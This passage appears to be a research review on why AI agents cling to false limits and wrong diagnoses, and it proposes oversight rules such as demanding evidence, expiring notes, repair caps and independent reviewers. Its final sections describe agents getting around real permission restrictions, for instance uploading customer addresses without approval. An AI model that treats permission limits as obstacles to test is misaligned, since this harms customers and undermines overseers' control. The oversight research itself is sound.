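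A reviewer from another model family may work better than having a model review its own answers. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model that reviewed its own answers found the most errors but also rejected 35 percent of the correct answers. It made 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 2.3 for a reviewer from another model family, which was the only reviewer to raise accuracy significantly.

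A reliable outside verdict helps even when it contains little information. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents that verification had failed and let them attempt one repair, agents completed 59 percent of the series instead of 51 percent. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points across models, but the share of series in which agents broke something that had worked also rose by 3 to 9 points. Agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their mistakes when told only that verification had failed, and between a quarter and a half when the message named the failing test. The verdicts came from tests written by the original human developers, so someone had to know the correct behaviour beforehand.

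### Requiring alternative explanations

Agents seldom abandon a first diagnosis. In *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), which covers faults in systems that run on several computers, only 26 of 124 runs ended with the agent blaming code outside the first two source files it had opened. The paper suggests giving each hypothesis a separate context but does not test this.

Asking an agent for more hypotheses has mixed results. In *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate rose from 4.7 to 19.1 percent when it had to keep five hypotheses instead of one, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 22.6 to 5.0 percent. Extra hypotheses are useful only if the agent can eliminate the wrong ones.

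*LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) tests those two abilities separately in a system for diagnosing problems. The full system scored 79.2 on 100 cases. Its score fell to 76.5 without the component that adds hypotheses and to 74.0 without the one that argues against them. Removing the hypothesis-adding component did more to worsen the list of candidate diagnoses, however. A perfect judge choosing from that list would have scored 89.2 with the extra hypotheses and 79.3 without them, so the full system often had a better diagnosis on its list than the one it chose.

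*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) suggests that agents have trouble working out what each explanation predicts. Claude Opus 4.6 always made the right diagnosis when the researchers supplied the predictions, but only 65 percent of the time when it had to derive them. GPT-5.1 fell from 91 to 56 percent. In one session of 24 experiments, an agent settled on a wrong diagnosis that predicted a reading of 0.79. Experiment 22 gave 0.60, which refuted the diagnosis, but the agent had already locked in its answer. A natural remedy is to require agents to write down what each explanation predicts and run a test that separates them before committing to one, but this procedure still needs to be tested.

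### Which tests involved false limits

Two experiments from earlier sections tested remedies on agents that believed in a limit that did not exist. In one, an agent had given up on placing blocks, and erasing the belief from its notes helped. In the other, Nakayashiki's agents dropped an outdated ban once they saw the record of its withdrawal, and they looked up that record far more often when they had four checks instead of two. The researchers already knew which belief was false in both experiments.

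The other methods have been tried mainly on related failures.

| Method | Problem in the tests |
|---|---|
| Monitor that reads unfinished runs | Failures of every kind, including false premises |
| Comparing hidden states | Variable behaviour on factual questions |
| Change notices, documentation and read-back | An outdated method that agents thought still worked |
| Fewer tools, more reasoning and instructions to investigate | A planted solution that agents overlooked |
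| Testable rules | Wrong expectations about what actions do |
| Notes and edited histories | A wrong value, or a false report that a change had succeeded or failed |
| Restarts | Failed software repairs, whatever the cause |
| Reviewers and outside verdicts | Mistakes in code and answers, whatever the cause |
| Alternative explanations | Wrong diagnoses |

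## Which human findings carry over to agents, and what follows for oversight

Few researchers have tested remedies on agents that believed in a nonexistent limit, so anyone who designs oversight for agents has to rely partly on research on people. Relying on it is safe only where agents respond as people do, which is true for some findings but not others.

### Why models keep to a wrong idea

In people, fixation seems to work through attention and memory. Chess players who missed the shorter mate kept looking at the squares that mattered for the familiar one. A break probably helps people partly because they forget the wrong idea.

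A language model's memory of a run doesn't fade the way human memory does. At each step, the model rereads the history, including its own earlier reasoning, and writes a continuation. If an agent states at step 2 that it lacks permission, that statement is still there, word for word, at step 40 unless the scaffold removes it. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why such a statement would keep influencing the agent.

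Language models imitate their own earlier responses. They readily pick up a pattern from a few examples in a prompt, and Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, argue that an agent's history works like a long list of such examples. They looked at the model's attention weights, which are calculated values that set how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the next one. When a model wrote the tenth word of a new response, for instance, it gave unusual weight to text around the tenth word of its earlier responses. As the history grew, the weight on the model's own responses rose, while the weight on the user's messages stayed about the same.

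Wan and colleagues then trained models to imitate their own past actions less. They had a model choose an action twice in the same situation, once with the full history and once with only the recent part, and trained it to prefer the action chosen with the shorter history. Qwen3-8B's average score on eight tasks rose by 2.0 to 4.6 points, depending on how much history it was given. Llama 3.1 8B's score barely changed, so the evidence that imitation causes the failures is modest.

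The sudo run seems to contain a case of imitation. At step 4 the agent wrote that it would create the group and users without sudo, but the command printed for that step is the one from step 3, with sudo still in it.

A second proposal is that errors breed errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words, each with a number. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning and no outside knowledge. If a model's accuracy per turn stayed at *p*, its chance of getting through *n* turns without a mistake would be *p*ⁿ, and that chance would fall to one half after

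*n* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*) turns.

At a constant 99 percent accuracy per turn, a model's chance of having made no errors falls to one half after about 69 turns. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance fell below one half within 15 turns. Constant accuracy would have to be about 95 percent per turn to produce that result, so the model's accuracy must have dropped as it went along.

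Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of earlier errors from that of a longer history by rewriting the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. This held even for models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

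A wrong total differs from a false belief about a system, and this experiment can't show why an agent would keep one belief and drop another. The third proposal comes closer to explaining that. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) argue that models make assumptions early in a conversation and then rely on them too heavily. They split complete instructions into pieces and revealed at most one per turn. A simulated user might first ask how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and later mention that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses two every 15 minutes.

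When an instruction was split over several messages, 15 models performed on average 39 percent worse on six kinds of task than when they got the whole instruction at once. They kept 95 percent of their performance when the same pieces arrived together in one message, so the rewording explains little of the drop. The models' best attempts got only 16 percent worse, but the gap between their good and bad attempts more than doubled. They could usually still do the task, but whether they did depended on how the conversation went.

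*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) offers a rival explanation, in which an early guess isn't simply a mistake. Real users would often object to a wrong guess, but the simulated users never did, so a model could take their next message as confirmation.

That is a fair criticism of the experiment, but users' silence can't fully explain the result. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also tested conversations in which the user first gave wrong values and then corrected them one at a time, and models still tended to keep to their earlier reasoning. The paper also examined wrong final answers to problems that the models usually solved when given all the information at once. GPT-4o traced 70 to 90 percent of these errors to the model's earlier responses, so the percentage is rough. Final answers resembled the previous response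 about equally closely whether they were right or wrong. Models therefore seem to copy their earlier responses in general, which helps when those responses are good. The agents in the calendar experiments similarly trusted both valid and outdated experience.

People and models may still get stuck for different reasons. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys explanations for human-like biases in models. Several have no counterpart in people, such as training to predict the next word, or a design in which each word can draw only on the words before it. Another explanation is that models learn from text written by biased people. If so, the biases would be real but inherited from that text, and a remedy that works on people by helping them forget might do nothing for a model. The survey also reports that older information disrupts recall of newer updates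 far more in models than in people.

### Seven predictions tested

Each finding about people can still serve as a prediction about agents.

| Finding in people | Verdict for agents |
|---|---|
| More practice strengthens the set | Supported |
| After a change, novices beat experienced people | Supported |
| General warnings do less than specific cues | Supported |
| Lifting a supposed limit is not enough | Contradicted in one easy task |
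| Greater skill protects | Contradicted for model size |
| Breaks help | Supported if the break clears the history |
| Fresh reviewers catch what the original worker cannot | Untested for false limits |

In the calendar experiments, agents with more practice at doing tasks the old way did worse after a change. Longer conversations were not the reason, because agents with equally long but valid experience still succeeded 97 to 100 percent of the time. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, put wrong answers into the conversation as if the model had given them earlier. Performance fell, and fell by at least another 14 percent as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. The wrong answers in the multiple-choice tests were random, so the models were copying mistakes they might never have made themselves.

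The evidence that novices have an advantage comes mainly from one set of experiments, but the effect there was large. Even a single success could create the habit. In most of the runs where a field had changed, the agent had never read the old documentation. Xu and colleagues found that such agents still repeated the old field 61 percent of the time. Researchers have properly tested the prediction only on methods that used to work, not on limits that never existed.

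Vague warnings are about as weak for agents as for people. A notice that the service had changed did little, but an instruction to read the documentation worked almost every time when it came with the user's request. Sinha and colleagues told models to re-check their previous total on every turn, with mixed results. Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the long checks then filled their context window. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic errors during the check.

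Agents' success also depends on where a cue appears, which nothing in the human research would have predicted. When Xu and colleagues gave agents the current documentation itself, they succeeded 99 percent of the time if it was in the user's message and 54 to 55 percent of the time if it was in the system prompt or the tool's description.

The nine-dot problem suggests that telling people that a supposed limit doesn't exist won't be enough, because once they learn that their lines may leave the square, they still have to find the lines. Nakayashiki's agents did drop the outdated ban once they saw that someone had withdrawn it, but their task was easy, since they only had to choose the discount once they knew it was allowed. A better human comparison for them is the Lego experiment, in which people were more willing to remove a brick once they knew it was free. In a hard task, an agent that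 learns the truth about a limit may well go on failing, as most of the puzzle-playing agents did after hearing that their board was lost.

Greater skill gave chess players some protection, but larger models do not seem to get the same benefit. Sinha and colleagues found that size did not protect models from their own earlier errors, and in Laban and Hayashi's experiment the strongest models lost about as large a share of their performance as the weakest. Reasoning protected models in Sinha and colleagues' adding task, but in Laban and Hayashi's conversations the performance of OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 fell as much as that of models that answered directly. The difference may come from the tasks. A model can redo a sum from the list of words, but when a user has left details out, longer answers give the model more room to make its own assumptions.

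All of those models are now old, but newer ones still differ in ways that general strength doesn't explain. For example, a user's wrong guess reduced GPT-5.6's accuracy far more than Claude Opus 5's. A chess rating measures skill at the task the player is doing, so model size is not its best counterpart. An agent's skill at running Linux machines, for example, might protect it in that work, but these studies did not measure that.

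A pause doesn't help a model that reads the same history afterwards, so the nearest equivalent of a break is to clear the history. Wan and colleagues compared four ways of handling the history on eight tasks, including mazes, web shopping and household chores. In one, the scaffold let the history grow to 12 rounds, then deleted all but the latest round. Another did the same but kept a summary.

| Model | Full history | Last six rounds | Cleared at 12 rounds | Cleared, with a summary |
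|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 | 67.5 |

All three small models did worst when they could see their full history. Adding summaries didn't help on average, so the benefit seems to come from forgetting. But forgetting can also hurt performance. On the household chores, GPT-4o mini did best with its full history, perhaps because it has to remember which cupboards it has searched.

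The timing of a restart also matters. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* works out when each failed coding run would have done better to start afresh. Restarting at that point would raise the expected success rate on those tasks from 44 to 57 percent. Restarting every run at step 10 would lower it by 7 points, because it would discard runs that are going well. When the researchers tried 240 real restarts at the best points, 39 percent succeeded, compared with an estimated 26 percent for carrying on. However, an overseer could not find those points during a run, because mapping each failure took about 330 trial continuations.

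The last prediction, about fresh reviewers, matters a great deal for oversight but has the least evidence. Reviewers have improved agents' work in some experiments and not in others, but those experiments covered mistakes of every kind. In *Executable Prefix Values*, restarting where an AI judge had marked the first mistake would have lowered the success rate by 3 to 8 points. One reason is that the two newest judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, each found a mistake in 8 of 10 runs that had succeeded. However, these judges could only read and not run commands, and a reviewer who can run `id` can much more reliably tell whether an agent is root.

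### Four rules for overseeing a run

The supported predictions lead to three rules. The fourth, on reviewers, is more of a bet.

1. An agent that reports a limit must show the command it ran and the output it got, before it starts on a workaround.
2. A limit stored in notes must have a source and an expiry date.
3. After a set number of repair steps, the agent must stop and check its diagnosis.
4. A reviewer sees the task, and the system if possible, before the agent's explanation.

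The first rule replaces a general warning with a specific requirement that the agent put its claim next to its evidence. In the sudo run, the agent would have had to put its claim that it could not create `/srv/shared` next to the message `sudo: not found`. Someone reading the two together can see that the error is about `sudo`, not about creating the directory. The agent might not see this, so the evidence should go to the overseer too.

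Writing down a date is unlikely to be enough for the second rule. When Xu and colleagues recorded the service's version in an agent's notes, the damage from outdated experience fell only from 27 to 20 percentage points, but it fell to 10 when they put the current documentation next to the notes. The scaffold should therefore enforce the date by turning an expired limit into a question the agent must answer before relying on it.

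Zhao and colleagues recommend a cap on repairs. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, so a cap of five would interrupt nearly half of them. A higher cap that makes the agent reconsider its diagnosis, without ending the run, does less harm when it triggers too early.

At the cap, the agent doesn't have to throw everything away. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, built a system called Loci for conversations in which the user has just rejected an assistant's proposal. A separate controller, which takes no part in the task, works out which of the assistant's inferences is probably at fault. It considers everything the user might want and gives each possibility *x* a probability *b*(*x*). Each inference *i* rules some possibilities out. The chance that the inference is wrong is the total probability of what it rules out:

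*c*ᵢ = Σ *b*(*x*) × [1 − *ℓ*ᵢ(*x*)]

Here *ℓ*ᵢ(*x*) is 1 if the inference allows *x* and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an assistant booking a flight has inferred that the user wants to leave before 6 p.m. and wants no stops. If, after the rejection, later flights have a total probability of 0.7 and flights with a stop have 0.2, the first inference scores 0.7 and the second 0.2. Loci keeps low-scoring inferences, asks the user about middling ones and deletes high-scoring ones without asking. In free-form conversations on four subjects, it needed 46 to 79 percent fewer extra turns than the best alternative to reach the right answer.

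Loci has two advantages that an overseer usually lacks: a complete list of possibilities and a signal, the user's rejection, that something has gone wrong. An agent working around an imaginary limit may get no such signal, so the repair cap has to trigger a check. It still makes sense to test the most doubtful belief that the workaround depends on and keep the rest.

The evidence for the fourth rule comes mostly from studies of people, such as the fingerprint examiners who changed their minds after hearing a misleading story, but there is some from agents. When Zhao and colleagues gave their monitor the task's requirements, it caught 22 percent of the failures in which an agent had ignored a requirement, up from 3 percent. The requirements made less difference for failures caused by real obstacles, of which the monitor caught 42 percent with them and 38 percent without. A reviewer who doesn't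 know the requirements may therefore notice that an agent is stuck but miss that it is building the wrong thing.

### The rules applied to an invented run

Suppose a company asks an agent to send a 240-megabyte file to a contractor through a file-transfer service. The agent has an eleven-month-old note that the service rejects files over 100 megabytes, so it spends 15 steps writing programs to split the file and join the pieces, and another 45 fixing the programs. If the note is out of date, the agent could have uploaded the file in one step.

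Under the rules, the note has expired and no output supports it, so the scaffold prompts the agent to test it. The agent makes a dummy file of the same size and uploads it, which takes two steps. If the upload works, the agent sends the real file and finishes in three steps instead of 60.

The test could also mislead the agent if the upload times out because of a network fault and the agent takes the timeout as proof that the limit exists. The agent would then build the splitter and reach the cap of ten repair steps, and the scaffold would call in a reviewer. The reviewer would get the task and access to the service, but not the agent's theory, and would find in six steps that a large upload works. With the final upload, the run would take 34 steps.

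If services lift limits like this one at a rate of 2 percent a month, an eleven-month-old note is wrong with probability 1 − 0.98¹¹, or about 20 percent. Suppose also that one test in five gives a misleading result when the limit is gone. The table gives the steps per run and the total for 100 such runs.

| Situation | Runs | No rules | Test only | Test, cap and reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The limit is real | 80 | 60 | 62 | 68 |
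| The limit has gone and the test shows it | 16 | 60 | 3 | 3 |
| The limit has gone but the test misleads | 4 | 60 | 62 | 34 |
| Total steps | 100 | 6,000 | 5,256 | 5,624 |

The test alone saves 744 steps, even though it changes nothing in 84 runs out of 100. Adding the cap and the reviewer uses up about half of that saving, because most reviews only confirm that the limit is real. The reviewer isn't worth having if the splitter would have worked in the end. But if the four misled runs would otherwise have delivered a damaged file, the reviewer takes 92 extra steps for each run it rescues, which is a small number if a failed delivery matters at all.

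Checking the output before calling the reviewer saves steps. A service with a real size limit often returns a message that the file is too large, whereas a timeout doesn't mention size. If every real limit produces a clear message, and the scaffold calls the reviewer only when the output doesn't state the limit, the total falls to 5,144 steps, fewer than for the test alone. This is a good reason to require the output as well as the agent's description of it.

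The same numbers can be used to set a rough expiry date for the assumption that the limit still applies. A two-step test that works four times in five and could save 59 steps will, on average, save more steps than it uses once the chance that the limit has gone passes about 4 percent. If the chance of the limit being removed is 2 percent a month, that takes about two months. A team that knew how often its own services change could set the date the same way.

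### Limits that an agent should not test

Now suppose the file contains customers' home addresses, and a second line in the notes says that addresses may go to outside companies only with the privacy office's approval. The upload would work, but that would show only that the service accepts the file, not that anyone had approved sending it. By then the addresses would have left the company.

The main danger in urging agents to doubt limits is that they may test a permission limit as if it were a technical one. A harmless attempt can settle what a system is able to do. It can't settle what somebody has allowed, and the attempt may itself be the violation. An agent should therefore check technical limits and refer permission limits to a person.

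The rules have to treat technical limits and permission limits differently, because an agent that must show a command and its output for every limit may run a forbidden command just to have something to show. For a permission limit, the evidence should be the wording of the instruction and the name of the person or office that issued it. When a technical limit expires, the agent may test it, but a permission limit should stay in force past its date until someone with the authority to withdraw it does so. Loci deletes a doubtful belief without asking when its score is high enough, which is acceptable for a guess about flight times but not for a restriction.

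Looking up whether a restriction still applies is safer than testing it by doing what it forbids. Nakayashiki's agents could read the record that withdrew the ban on discounts without giving any customer a discount. If they had found no such record, the right course would have been to ask whether the ban still applied.

Error messages can reflect rules as well as technical faults. `Permission denied` usually means that the machine is enforcing a rule somebody set. In the sudo run, the user had asked for a directory under `/srv`, so trying a plain `mkdir` there was within the agent's task. If that had returned `Permission denied`, the agent could reasonably have run `id` to see which account it was using and reported the result. The user's request would not have covered looking for a password or another account with more rights.

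Anthropic's review of its own sessions showed that agents sometimes go around real restrictions. An instruction such as "don't accept that something is impossible" could make this more common. The instruction "check whether the service accepts files of this size" carries much less risk, because it names one technical fact and a harmless way to test it.

An agent can't always tell whether a limit is technical or a matter of permission. If a folder rejects new files, for example, the disk may be full or someone may have locked it. Asking seems the better default, because a breach can take much longer to put right than a question takes to answer. If a colleague needs five minutes to answer and a breach would take an eight-hour working day to put right, asking is worthwhile once there is about a 1 percent chance that the limit is a matter of permission. Many breaches would take far more than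 a day to put right.

Asking about everything would also fail, because people who get dozens of requests a day start approving them unread. The agent can ask fewer questions by testing apparent technical limits instead of asking about them. But an overseer shouldn't rely entirely on the agent to distinguish technical limits from restrictions that need permission to lift. If the agent's account has no access to the address file until the privacy office grants it, nothing will leave the company even if the agent mistakes the restriction for a technical fault and tries the upload.
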